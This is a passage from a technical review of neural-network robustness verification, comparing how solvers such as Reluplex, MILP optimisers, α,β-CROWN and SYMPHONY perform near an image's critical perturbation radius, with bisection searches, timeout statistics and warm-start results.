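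The slowest query for input 1 was also next to the change of answer, taking 609 seconds at 0.025. But the query at 0.05, on the other side of the change, took only 24 seconds, the shortest of the five. The query at 0.075 took ten times as long, and the one at 0.1 took 135 seconds. Distance from $\varepsilon^*$ cannot explain this order, because the times would then fall steadily from 0.05 onwards.

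The way the solver searches is a more likely explanation. As Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Reluplex encodes a robustness query as a choice between alternatives, one for each wrong class, so an aircraft network has four. The solver may finish quickly if it starts with an alternative that contains a counterexample, but otherwise it first has to prove that the alternative contains none. A larger region contains more counterexamples, but the solver also has to deal with more unstable neurons before it reaches one.

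Inputs 2, 3 and 5 are safe at every tested radius, so their critical radii are at least 0.1. Their solving times rise with each increase in radius, by a total factor of about 1,200 for input 2, 860 for input 3 and 2,400 for input 5, whose last query took four hours. Times should rise like this below a peak, but they could also rise without one. Much of Reluplex's speed comes from fixing the states of some neurons in advance, and Katz and colleagues note that it can fix fewer of them in a larger region. Solving would therefore slow down as the radius grows even if the nearest counterexample were far away. The five times for input 5 can't show whether its critical radius is, say, 0.11 or 1.1.

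Comparing different inputs at the same radius partly avoids this problem. All five inputs are safe at a radius of 0.025. Inputs 1 and 4, where 0.025 is at least half the critical radius, took 609 and 656 seconds. Inputs 2, 3 and 5, where it is at most a quarter, took 57, 53 and 221 seconds. This comparison is the best evidence in the table for the peak, but it is weak. The number of unstable neurons can differ between inputs at the same radius, and five inputs are too few to separate that effect from the effect of distance to $\varepsilon^*$.

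The tested radii are also far apart. For input 4, a radius of 0.05 could be anywhere from 1 per cent above the critical radius to almost twice that radius, so it is unclear how close to $\varepsilon^*$ the input's longest time occurred.

### A fixed region and a moving threshold

In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz and colleagues also fixed the radius at 0.018 and asked whether any of the network's five scores could change by a given amount or more within it. A larger allowed change is easier to satisfy, so the safe cases are on the right of the table. The times are again in seconds, for a solver running on one machine.

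| Input | Allowed change 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | violated, 5 | violated, 7,548 | verified, 38,161 |
| 2 | verified, 1,272 | verified, 989 | verified, 747 |
| 3 | verified, 460 | verified, 480 | verified, 400 |
| 4 | violated, 17 | verified, 774 | verified, 512 |
| 5 | verified, 1,479 | verified, 1,115 | verified, 934 |

This is the same kind of test as changing the constant in the margin of the invented network. Along each row, the region and the network stay fixed and only the distance between the threshold and the largest actual change varies, so a growing region cannot explain any difference in time.

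For inputs 2, 4 and 5, verified queries get between a third and two fifths faster over the tested range as the threshold moves away from the point where the answer changes. Query times for input 3 stay nearly flat, with the longest in the middle. For input 1, the answer changes from verified to violated between 0.02 and 0.03. The verified query closest to the change took more than ten hours and the violated one about two, compared with 5 seconds at 0.01.

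Input 1 also illustrates how much the time for a violated query depends on the order of the search. Katz and colleagues repeated the experiment on five machines, checking the five scores in parallel. The verified query at 0.03 ran about four times faster. The violated query at 0.02 ran almost ten times faster, taking 785 seconds instead of 7,548, which is more than five machines could achieve by sharing the same work. The single machine probably spent most of its two hours on scores that cannot change enough before it reached one that can, whereas the parallel run ended as soon as it found a counterexample for any score.

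### Exact radii by repeated queries

The table of radii leaves $\varepsilon^*$ uncertain by a factor of two, but a complete solver can narrow this range by testing more radii. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to do this for a handwritten-digit classifier. Their network has three layers of 24 neurons and about 20,000 weights, and classifies 97 per cent of images correctly.

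They took ten images and, for each of the nine wrong digits, searched for the nearest input that the network classifies as that digit. An image's critical radius is the smallest of the nine distances. Each search starts with an attack that Carlini and Wagner published the same year, which minimises the distance to the original image plus a penalty that disappears once the network classifies the input as the wanted digit. The solver then takes the interval from 0 to the distance the attack found and bisects it until it is shorter than 0.001.

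A search that starts at a distance of 0.042 needs six queries, and the last one lies within 0.001 of the exact value, or less than 3 per cent for a minimum of 0.038. Every completed search has therefore solved queries very close to the radius where the answer changes.

Carlini and colleagues ran the 90 searches on the network described above and on a copy hardened by training on attacked images. The table gives average $\ell_\infty$ distances for the searches that finished.

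| Network | Searches finished | Distance found by the attack | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Hardened | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

On both networks the attack's result exceeded the minimum by about 12 per cent on average, but in many searches the exact minimum was 30 or 40 per cent below the attack's result. For an image of a 9 on the hardened network, the differences ranged from 21 to 47 per cent across the wrong digits. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest counterexample and settled in a worse local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues started it a small step towards the true minimum, it got there, but starting it after random steps did not help much.

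These averages come from a biased sample, because 52 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network timed out. Over all 90, the attack's average distance was 0.063, so the average for the unfinished searches was about 0.078, nearly twice that of the finished ones. Reluplex mostly found exact minima where a counterexample was close and the regions were small. Where a search timed out, Carlini and colleagues used the smallest distance found so far as the minimum, so the 6 per cent overshoot they report for all 90 is probably too low.

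The difference between the two networks goes against this pattern. Counterexamples to the hardened network are about five times as far away, so the regions are larger and each search needs more queries, yet more than twice as many searches finished on the hardened network. Carlini and colleagues suspected that it makes less use of the kinks in its ReLU neurons. They counted the neurons that change state between the original image and the counterexample, and found no significant difference between the networks. That count compares only two inputs, but a solver has to deal with every neuron that can change state anywhere in the region, and that number could still differ.

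Carlini and colleagues report how many searches finished but not how long they took, so their results cannot show a peak in solving time. An unfinished search could have failed on its first query, far from the minimum, or on its last. A later study that ran such searches for thousands of images in parallel set a time limit on each query, which makes the failures easier to locate.

### Exact radii by direct minimisation

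Tjeng and colleagues did not need a sequence of queries, because they made the radius a variable and let an optimiser minimise it. For an original image $x$ and a changed image $x'$, the problem is to find the smallest $\varepsilon$ such that

$$\varepsilon \ge x'_j - x_j \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon \ge x_j - x'_j \quad\text{for every pixel } j,$$

and the network puts $x'$ in a wrong class. Each unstable neuron, with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $y$, gets a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

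$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1 - a).$$

Setting $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$, and setting $a = 1$ forces $y = z$. All the constraints are linear, so the problem is a mixed-integer linear program.

Tjeng and colleagues found the nearest counterexample for each of 100 images of handwritten digits, on small networks such as those with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons. As in the searches with Reluplex, the counterexample had to belong to a chosen wrong class. Every run finished, and the average time was two to three orders of magnitude shorter than the times another group had reported for Reluplex on the same task.

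Earlier the same year, Katz and colleagues had reached the opposite ranking. They gave Gurobi, the commercial optimiser that Tjeng and colleagues later used, eight simple properties of the aircraft networks with a limit of four hours each. Gurobi solved three in about a second and timed out on the other five, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds. The two comparisons used different tasks, and Tjeng and colleagues also first computed much tighter limits $l$ and $u$ for every neuron. The times in the aircraft tables therefore depend on the 2017 prototype as much as on the queries. Marabou, a later solver that at first used the Reluplex procedure, now by default uses one that minimises the total amount by which an assignment violates the ReLU constraints.

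Minimisation gives one running time per image, so a plot of time against radius is a horizontal line, as in the previous section, where computing the exact minimum margin takes the same number of cases at every radius. But the optimiser can stop only when it has shown that no counterexample is closer than the best one it has found, which amounts to proving the query just below the critical value $\varepsilon^*$. All 100 runs finished, so these proofs are feasible for networks with 40 to 60 hidden neurons. Other researchers have since used exactly known radii to build test queries just below $\varepsilon^*$.

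Exact minima also show how much of the verification gap comes from attacks and how much from proofs. Tjeng and colleagues compared the minima with the radii that fast relaxation methods could prove safe. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the best of these methods could prove safe a radius less than half the true minimum. The attack in Carlini and colleagues' experiment overestimated the minimum by about 12 per cent. The two experiments used different networks and methods, but on classifiers of this size most of the gap seems to lie below the true minimum, where the solver needs a proof.

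Attacks do worse when they have to find a counterexample within a fixed radius close to the critical one. Tjeng and colleagues also tested four convolutional networks with 4,804 neurons each, trained with another group's robust training method for radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The solver settled all 10,000 test images for each network at the radius used in training. The table gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that have a counterexample, and the share of those images that projected gradient descent missed. Both follow from the error rates in their paper.

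| Radius | Correct images with a counterexample | Share missed by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 14.4% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 22.9% | 43% |

They then grouped the images by exact minimum distance, in steps of 0.01, and ran the attack once from a random start. It nearly always succeeded when the minimum distance was much smaller than the query radius, and its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached the radius. The attack on the invented network behaves the same way just above 0.5. Tjeng and colleagues also explain the drop by noting that few starting points lead to a counterexample when only a small part of the region contains any.

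For the proofs, the closest thing to evidence of a peak is the number of cases the optimiser explored. On the network trained for a radius of 0.1, more than 95 per cent of the images needed no splitting, and the hardest one needed 1,387 cases. This would happen if a few images had critical radii close to 0.1 and the rest were far from it. However, the published figures do not arrange the cases by distance from $\varepsilon^*$, and the hard images could instead be those with many unstable neurons.

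Tjeng and colleagues found that unstable neurons affect how long a query takes. They compared two networks at a radius of 0.1, each with 4,804 neurons but trained differently. One averaged 121 unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds, and the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. The faster network's number of unstable neurons also jumps when the radius exceeds 0.102, just above the radius it was trained for. Queries on this network could therefore slow down near 0.1 regardless of an image's critical radius.

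## Searching for the critical radius of thousands of images

The exact searches of 2017 covered at most 100 images at a time, on small networks. In a study of robustness distributions, Bosman and colleagues searched for the critical radius of 2,301 pairs of a network and an image and recorded how many queries failed. Their first experiment used 12 handwritten-digit classifiers that are common in verification research. All are fully connected and were trained conventionally, without attacked images, and the largest has about 3,000 neurons. For each network, they took 100 training images and 100 test images and kept those that the network classifies correctly.

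### Bisection with several queries at once

The search used 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Each query ran on one processor core with a time limit of one hour.

Ordinary bisection over 200 radii should need at most eight queries. But each query has to wait for the previous one, which may take an hour, and a query that times out does not show whether the critical radius is above or below the radius tested. Bosman and colleagues therefore adapted a method that runs $k$ queries on the same image at once, at radii that divide the remaining range into $k+1$ equal parts.

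If a network is robust at one radius around an image, it is also robust at every smaller radius, so one query's result can make another query unnecessary. The program cancels the query at the smaller radius if the one at the larger radius verifies robustness, and cancels the query at the larger radius if the one at the smaller radius finds a counterexample. When a result does not settle the query still running, the program starts a new one in the remaining range.

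Suppose that $k = 2$ and that an image has a critical radius of 0.062 (an invented value). If the smaller query finishes first whenever it finds a counterexample, the search runs like this:

| Round | Smaller radius | Larger radius | Range left for $\varepsilon^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133, violated | 0.267, cancelled | 0 to 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.045, verified | 0.089, violated | 0.045 to 0.089 |
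| 3 | 0.059, verified | 0.075, violated | 0.059 to 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.065, violated | 0.069, cancelled | 0.059 to 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.061, verified | 0.063, violated | 0.061 to 0.063 |

The search ends when the largest safe radius and the smallest violated radius are adjacent on the grid. Bosman and colleagues then take the safe radius, here 0.061, as a lower bound on the critical radius.

They compared five values of $k$ on the training images. The table gives averages per search.

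| Queries at once | Queries started | Waiting time | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 11.8 | 1.9 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 4 | 18.3 | 1.5 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 8 | 28.5 | 1.2 hours | 7.6 hours |
| 16 | 22.5 | 1.6 hours | 4.3 hours |

Running more queries at once shortens the wait up to $k = 8$, but it uses more processor time because the program cancels many of them partway through. At $k = 16$, each query has less memory and the wait gets longer again. All five settings gave the same critical radii, and Bosman and colleagues used $k = 2$ for the rest of their work on fully connected digit networks.

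The averages for one and two queries at once exceed the theoretical maximums of 8 and 11. Those maximums assume that at most one query goes unanswered, but many searches had more, including one ordinary bisection that needed 74 queries.

### Searches that end with a gap

Bosman and colleagues call a termination critical when at least one query between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest violated radius ended in a timeout, a memory failure or another error. The verification gap for that image is then wider than one grid step.

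On the 12 conventionally trained networks, this happened in 61 of the 2,301 searches (less than 3 per cent). In all the others, the solver settled two queries 0.002 apart with the critical radius between them. The average critical radius of these networks on test images is between 0.027 and 0.068, so 0.002 is typically 3 to 7 per cent of it. For networks of this size, queries very close to $\varepsilon^*$ therefore almost always finish within an hour. They may still be slower than other queries, but a one-hour time limit is too long to show this.

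Bosman and colleagues then turned to networks that are harder to verify. Some were adversarially trained, meaning that their training data included attacked images. The attack was either projected gradient descent or FGSM, a faster attack that takes a single gradient step. Others were convolutional, and some classified small colour photographs or German traffic signs. For the convolutional networks and all networks on photographs and traffic signs, the researchers ran α,β-CROWN on graphics processors. They used ordinary bisection for these networks because they could not reliably cancel queries on graphics processors. On photographs and traffic signs, the radii were multiples of 1/255, about 0.0039.

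The table shows selected results. The share of critical terminations, the gap and the average lower bound on $\varepsilon^*$ are for test images only, while the failure counts include both training and test images.

| Network | Training | Critical terminations | Average gap | Average lower bound on $\varepsilon^*$ | Timeouts | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, 512 neurons | conventional | 5% | 0.002 | 0.031 | 3 | 8 |
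| | FGSM | 31% | 0.003 | 0.174 | 209 | 0 |
| | gradient descent | 35% | 0.003 | 0.268 | 178 | 2 |
| Digits, small convolutional | conventional | 76% | 0.012 | 0.138 | 484 | 627 |
| | gradient descent | 98% | 0.037 | 0.159 | 1,884 | 1,791 |
| | DiffAI | 73% | 0.006 | 0.149 | 156 | 271 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected, about 6,000 neurons | conventional | 63% | 0.010 | 0.007 | 291 | 0 |
| | FGSM | 76% | 0.028 | 0.014 | 900 | 0 |
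| Traffic signs, convolutional, about 221,000 neurons | conventional | 85% | 0.016 | none | 0 | 564 |
| | gradient descent | 100% | 0.048 | none | 0 | 2,108 |

For all but one of the convolutional networks for digits and traffic signs, between 76 and 100 per cent of the searches ended in a critical termination. The exception, at 73 per cent, was the network trained with DiffAI, a method that computes an over-approximation of the network's possible outputs over a region and includes it in the training objective. DiffAI thus favours networks on which relaxations are accurate.

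The DiffAI network has about the same average critical radius as the other two networks with its architecture. But its average gap is half that of the conventionally trained network and a sixth that of the network trained with gradient descent. Its searches took 160 GPU hours, compared with 537 and 1,957 for the other two.

The DiffAI network behaves much like the invented network with 20 pairs of neurons when the relaxation improves without becoming exact. In the invented network, the range of hard radii shrinks towards $\varepsilon^*$, but queries right next to $\varepsilon^*$ stay hard. On the DiffAI network, the gap is small, but nearly three quarters of the searches still had at least one failed query. The comparison is imperfect because more than half of the failures on this network were errors rather than timeouts.

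Bosman and colleagues saw more timeouts after adversarial training on every fully connected network they tested. On the digit network with 512 neurons, training with FGSM raised the average critical radius from 0.031 to 0.174 and the number of timeouts by a factor of about 70. Training with gradient descent raised the radius to 0.268 and the number of timeouts by a factor of about 59. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment with Reluplex, however, more searches finished on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. The two studies used different solvers, networks and time limits, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

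### How much the failures reveal

For the fully connected networks, Bosman and colleagues attribute the many critical terminations to "the complexity of the verification queries around the transition phase", meaning radii close to the boundary between safe and violated. There are several reasons to be careful with this explanation.

The first is the definition of a critical termination. A failed query counts only if it lies inside the verification gap, which always contains the critical radius. If a solver could answer only the queries at 0.001 and 0.399, every search would end in a critical termination, although most of the failed queries would be far from $\varepsilon^*$. The percentages in the table could therefore come from a solver that fails almost everywhere. Only the width of the gap, compared with the critical radius, shows how close the failures are to $\varepsilon^*$.

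For the convolutional digit network trained with gradient descent, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds on $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.037, about 23 per cent of the average lower bound. For the fully connected traffic-sign network trained with FGSM, the gap is twice the lower bound. A typical search on that network proves safety up to 0.014 and finds a counterexample at about 0.042, and $\varepsilon^*$ could be anywhere in between. Because these two radii differ by a factor of three, the failed queries between them cannot all be described as close to $\varepsilon^*$.

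Bisection also makes most of its queries near $\varepsilon^*$. In the worked example, four of the ten queries are within 5 per cent of the critical radius, compared with only four of the 200 radii on the grid. Even if every query had the same chance of failing, about 40 per cent of the failures would fall in that band. Showing that queries near $\varepsilon^*$ are harder therefore requires the share of queries that fail at each distance, not the number of failures.

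Memory failures also complicate the results. In the first experiment with one query at a time, 5,643 of 14,547 queries ran out of memory and only 119 reached the time limit. With two at a time, there were 131 memory failures and 191 timeouts, for the same networks, images and verifier. The difficulty of the queries cannot explain such a large change. On the convolutional traffic-sign network in the table, every failure was an error rather than a timeout, and a query took less than half a minute on average. For most images, the solver could not prove any radius safe, so the gap starts at zero. Although 85 to 100 per cent of these searches ended in critical terminations, they don't show how long a query near $\varepsilon^*$ would take.

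The traffic-sign networks without convolutions do not have this problem, because all their failures were timeouts. The quoted explanation also covers the fully connected network for photographs, where errors outnumbered timeouts by more than 30 to one.

Bosman and colleagues do not plot running time against $\varepsilon/\varepsilon^*$. With parallel bisection, such a plot would be incomplete because the time a cancelled query would have needed is unknown. At $k = 2$, the program cancelled 1,961 queries, about one in seven.

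The best evidence for a peak in this study comes from the adversarially trained digit networks without convolutions. About a third of their searches failed at some point, almost always by timing out rather than running out of memory. The average gap was still only 0.003, and the smallest possible gap is 0.002. Since the searches without failures have a gap of 0.002, the average for those with failures must be roughly 0.004 to 0.007, which is 1 to 4 per cent of these networks' average critical radius.

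The growth of the region alone does not easily explain this result. Suppose solving time depended only on the radius and passed one hour at, say, 0.15 for every image. Images with a critical radius below 0.15 would then have no failures, and an image with a critical radius of 0.30 would have a gap of 0.15. The observed gaps are far smaller. To produce them, the solver would have to start timing out at a different radius for each image, just below that image's own $\varepsilon^*$, as the claim about the critical radius predicts. The concentration of queries near $\varepsilon^*$ cannot explain the result either, because the solver answered the queries at both ends of each gap, only one or two steps from the ones that failed.

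The gap does not show which side of $\varepsilon^*$ the failed queries were on. When a query times out at a radius between a safe one and a violated one, the solver may have failed either to complete a proof or to find a counterexample.

### One radius for many images

Most verification experiments choose one radius, run the solver on many images and report the average time, without searching for $\varepsilon^*$. Bosman and colleagues' results explain why a sharp peak can disappear from such an average.

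The critical radius varies a lot between images. For a nine-layer digit network with 200 neurons in eight of its layers, it averages 0.072 over the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.038. For 11 of the 12 conventionally trained networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the critical radii are log-normally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. At a radius of 0.04, the largest network is robust on 66 per cent of the images it classifies correctly, and another is robust on 49 per cent.

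An image's critical radius on one network is also a poor guide to its critical radius on another. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical radius on each network and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between two networks averaged 0.55 on training images, with a range of 0.18 to 0.82, and 0.39 on test images. An experimenter therefore cannot find $\varepsilon^*$ once on a small network and reuse it for a larger one.

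A rough calculation shows how much averaging can hide. Take a log-normal distribution with the average and spread of the nine-layer network, and invent the solving times. A query takes one hour if its radius is within 10 per cent of the image's own $\varepsilon^*$, and 10 seconds otherwise. Each image then has a peak 360 times as high as its surroundings. The average over all images looks different:

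| Radius of all queries | Images within 10% of their own $\varepsilon^*$ | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.2% | 20 seconds |
| 0.030 | 5% | 200 seconds |
| 0.064 | 16% | 590 seconds |
| 0.120 | 7% | 260 seconds |
| 0.200 | 1% | 50 seconds |

The peak is now broad. Even at its highest point, a radius of 0.064, five out of six images are in their easy range. The peak lies near the middle of the distribution of critical radii, so its position depends on which images the experimenter picked. An experiment that stops at 0.064 would find only a rising curve, which would also appear if the solver simply slowed down as the region grew. Competition benchmarks have the same problem whenever many images share a radius.

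Two published sweeps of this kind show how hard the interpretation is.

The older one concerns binarized neural networks, whose weights and neuron outputs take only two values. A verifier can therefore write a robustness query as a logical formula and hand it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that make a formula true. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, built such a system and tested it at two radii for each data set. The table also includes times they quote from another group, which verified networks of the same architecture with ordinary weights under a limit of 120 seconds per query. All times are solving times averaged over the test images.

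| Data and architecture | Radius | Binarized | Ordinary | Timeouts, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 0.1 | 0.0004 s | 0.49 s | 0.05% |
| Digits, small | 0.3 | 0.0006 s | 2.78 s | 1.02% |
| Digits, large | 0.1 | 0.0025 s | 0.27 s | 0% |
| Digits, large | 0.3 | 0.0039 s | 37.45 s | 24.1% |
| Photographs, small | 2/255 | 0.0013 s | 13.50 s | 1.86% |
| Photographs, small | 8/255 | 0.0014 s | 22.33 s | 2.47% |
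| Photographs, large | 2/255 | 0.0097 s | 29.88 s | 9.6% |
| Photographs, large | 8/255 | 0.0090 s | 20.14 s | 5.4% |

On digits, all the times increase with the radius, and the time for the large ordinary network increases by a factor of about 140. On photographs, the times for the binarized networks hardly change, and the large ordinary network takes less time at the larger radius.

We can infer little about $\varepsilon^*$ from either pattern. The accuracy on unchanged images differs between the two radii in every row (for example, 97.4 and 94.3 per cent for the small binarized digit network), so these appear to be different networks, each trained for its own radius. A change in time could come from the radius, the training, or the number of images whose critical radius is nearby. Two points also cannot show a peak, only a rise, a fall or no change.

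Rounding may also help explain the nearly flat times on photographs. Before a binarized network processes an image, Jia and Rinard round the pixel values to multiples of a fixed step, and for adversarial training at radius $\varepsilon$ that step can be $2\varepsilon$. A pixel that may move by $\varepsilon$ in either direction then usually has only two possible rounded values, whether $\varepsilon$ is 2/255 or 8/255. The SAT solver therefore has to consider the same number of cases per pixel even though the region is larger.

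The newer sweep measures a change by the number of pixels it alters, so the critical radius is a whole number of pixels. An attacker may pick any pixels, up to a budget, and give them any valid value. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, verify this property by branch and bound on the positions of the changed pixels instead of on neuron states. For a digit image with 784 pixels, there are about 80 million ways to choose three pixels and 2.4 trillion ways to choose five, so the solver uses linear bounds on the margin to rule out large groups of choices at once. The worst case of such a bound within a budget of five is easy to compute by adding up the five largest reductions that single pixels can cause.

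Their main results include 11 networks tested at each budget from three to six. The results for a fully connected digit network with 1,000 neurons are typical of the trend.

| Budget (pixels) | Images without a known counterexample | Verified within 30 minutes | Average time of the verified ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 | 91 | 4.7 s |
| 4 | 82 | 81 | 82.3 s |
| 5 | 68 | 47 | 192.4 s |
| 6 | 59 | 13 | 401.1 s |

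Across all their networks, Deng and colleagues verified 99.8 per cent of the candidate images at a budget of three, 98.8 per cent at four, 86.6 per cent at five and about 57 per cent at six.

The curve rises steeply, but the way it was constructed prevents it from falling. Before running the verifier, Deng and colleagues attacked each image and excluded it at every budget where they knew of a counterexample. Nearly all the quick answers above the critical radius would have come from the excluded images. The average time also leaves out queries that timed out, so at a budget of six it covers only the 13 easiest of 59 images.

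Between budgets of five and six pixels, the number of candidates in the table drops from 68 to 59, so the attack's smallest counterexample has exactly six pixels for nine images. Since 21 queries went unanswered at a budget of five, at least 12 of them concerned images whose nearest known counterexample was two or more pixels beyond the budget. Either the attack missed a closer counterexample, or the solver failed at some distance from $\varepsilon^*$ because the number of possible pixel choices had grown too large. The second explanation is plausible because going from five to six pixels multiplies the number of choices by 130.

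Thus neither the sweep over pixel budgets nor the one on binarized networks can distinguish a curve that rises with the radius from a peak blurred by averaging. But Deng and colleagues recorded the size of the smallest known counterexample for each image. Grouping the running times by the difference between the budget and that size would come close to the proper test, at least for images on which the attack is accurate.

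### Reusing what the solver learned at a larger radius

The queries in a bisection are almost the same. They involve the same network and nested regions, and in the last rounds the radii differ by a few per cent. A standard verifier still starts each query from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse part of the work from one query in the next.

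They keep the conflicts, which, like Davis and Wu's cuts, are combinations of neuron states that no counterexample can have. Suppose that no counterexample within a radius of 0.075 has neuron 3 active and neuron 8 inactive. Every input within 0.065 is also within 0.075, so the solver can skip that combination at the smaller radius too. A conflict found at a smaller radius may not hold at a larger one, because the larger region contains more inputs. Each query therefore reuses the conflicts from all earlier queries at larger radii and none from those at smaller radii.

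After a verified answer, bisection moves only to larger radii, so it never reuses the conflicts from that proof, even though proofs usually produce the most conflicts because they have to close every case. A query therefore inherits conflicts only from earlier queries that found a counterexample or timed out. If an attack finds the counterexample before the solver splits any neurons, that query passes on no conflicts.

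The verifier passes the inherited conflicts to a SAT solver, which checks them against each new combination of neuron states that branch and bound reaches. If the conflicts rule out the combination, the verifier needs no further work on that case. If they leave only one possible state for another neuron, the verifier doesn't need to split on that neuron.

Elsaleh and colleagues added conflict reuse to Marabou and searched for the critical radius of 1,000 test images to a precision of 0.001. Their network recognises digits and has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, a layout also found among Bosman and colleagues' 12 networks. Reusing conflicts cut the average time per search from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up, and increased the number of finished searches from 160 to 185. Marabou recorded an average of 107 conflicts per search, but inherited conflicts closed a case or fixed a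 neuron's state only about eight times per search. Closing a single case can avoid searching a large subtree, which may explain how so few uses could noticeably shorten the searches.

More than 800 of the 1,000 searches remained unfinished with either method. On the network with the same layout, Bosman and colleagues' solver found a critical radius for every image, though it had an hour for each query and used a grid half as fine. The choice of solver evidently matters more here than the reuse of conflicts. The reported times cover whole searches, so the saving could come from the queries near $\varepsilon^*$ or from the earlier ones further out.

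Reusing conflicts worked better on a different task, where it cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up. Elsaleh and colleagues verified properties of a controller for docking spacecraft, and whenever a query timed out, they cut its input region in half and tried each half separately. Each half lies inside the original region, so the solver can reuse every conflict from the failed attempt, including those from the hardest part of the search. Bosman and colleagues' warmstarting of integer programs also passes information between radii, but it reuses the optimiser's own search instead of a list of conflicts.

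## Violated properties when the solver has no attack or the attack fails

A single counterexample settles a violated query, but the solver still has to find one. Bosman and colleagues' study of warmstarting used SYMPHONY, an open-source integer programming solver that does not run an attack, so their results show what happens to violated queries without a dedicated search for counterexamples. They chose SYMPHONY because its methods for reusing an earlier search are documented, and they caution that it is not a state-of-the-art verifier.

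### An optimiser without an attack

Bosman and colleagues tested three fully connected networks on ten random test images of handwritten digits, using only the images that each network classifies correctly. For each image they ran queries at 20 radii, starting at 0.001 and rising in steps of 0.02. They then moved up from the largest verified radius and down from the smallest violated one in steps of 0.002, stopping in each direction when a query timed out. Each query had a one-hour limit.

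| Network | Violated | Verified | Timeout | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 10 | 104 | 144 | 2 |
| mnist-net_256x2 | 26 | 118 | 138 | 1 |
| mnist-net_256x4 | 0 | 63 | 192 | 0 |

Only 36 of the 798 queries ended with a counterexample, although most radii on the coarse grid should have had one. For an image with a critical radius of 0.05, a typical value for such networks in the study of robustness distributions, 17 of the 20 grid radii are above the critical radius. Bosman and colleagues note that most of the queries they expected to be violated timed out.

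The timeouts are also too spread out to form a peak. The fine search stops at the first timeout in each direction, so it adds at most two timeouts per image, or 60 across the three networks. At least 414 of the 474 timeouts therefore come from the coarse grid. This averages about 14 of the 20 grid radii per image, but only two grid radii can be next to ε*. For a typical image, a graph of time against radius would climb to the one-hour limit and then stay flat.

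The way an integer-programming solver works can explain this. Its relaxation lets the neurons' 0-or-1 variables take values in between. Unless one of its general heuristics finds a real input to the network by luck, the solver obtains one only when all of these variables come out as exactly 0 or 1. With hundreds of unstable neurons, that may not happen until the solver has fixed most of the variables by splitting.

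A dedicated verifier can avoid this wait by running the network on the pixel values of the relaxed solution. This test settles every query above ε* in the invented network. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) points out that verifiers based on linear bounds get these pixel values without extra computation, because a linear bound is lowest at the corner of the cube where each pixel has moved by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its coefficient.

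The formulation may add to the delay, because a solver that completes the maximisation continues after finding a counterexample. Its running time therefore need not fall at radii above ε*, as with the exact minimum margin in the invented network. Bosman and colleagues also did not use bound propagation, which would have given each neuron tighter limits and the solver a better relaxation.

In the warmstarting comparison on mnist-net_256x2, the few violated queries that finished averaged 142 seconds from scratch, while the verified ones averaged 730. These averages leave out the violated queries that timed out, which were probably several times as numerous as those that finished, so they are weak evidence that violated queries are easy.

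### Warm starts for verified, violated and timed-out queries

To warm-start a query, SYMPHONY loads the search tree and the cutting planes (extra constraints that tighten the relaxation) from a query it has already solved. The bounds from the old tree remain usable because of a property of linear programs. For every end node $i$ of the tree, the optimiser has a bound that is a linear function of the constraints' right-hand sides, collected in a vector $d$:

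$$l_i(d) = c_{B_i}^{\top} B_i^{-1} d + \beta_i.$$

The matrix $B_i$ and the numbers $c_{B_i}$ and $\beta_i$ come from the old solution. In Bosman and colleagues' formulation, the radius appears only in the right-hand sides, so the formula also gives a valid bound for the new radius. The smallest $l_i(d)$ over all end nodes therefore bounds the whole new query before the solver splits anything. If the bounds in the old proof were stronger than needed, they can settle a slightly larger radius without further splits. Otherwise, only the end nodes whose bounds are now too weak need more splitting.

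The table gives average times in seconds for pairs of queries that differ only in the radius. The "source" is the query solved first, and the "target" is the query that reuses its tree.

| Source and target | Network | Pairs | From scratch | Warm-started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verified, verified | mnist-net | 968 | 538 | 16 |
| | mnist-net_256x2 | 648 | 730 | 83 |
| | mnist-net_256x4 | 164 | 503 | 21 |
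| violated, violated | mnist-net_256x2 | 120 | 142 | 731 |
| verified, timeout | mnist-net | 30 | 3,600 | 877 |
| | mnist-net_256x4 | 140 | 3,600 | 341 |
| violated, timeout | mnist-net_256x2 | 21 | 3,600 | 512 |

Warm starts cut the time for verified targets by 89 to 97 per cent. When the image changed but the network and radius stayed the same, the reduction was 82 to 96 per cent. When the network changed, the average time fell from 978 to 350 seconds, but 43 of the 133 targets took longer.

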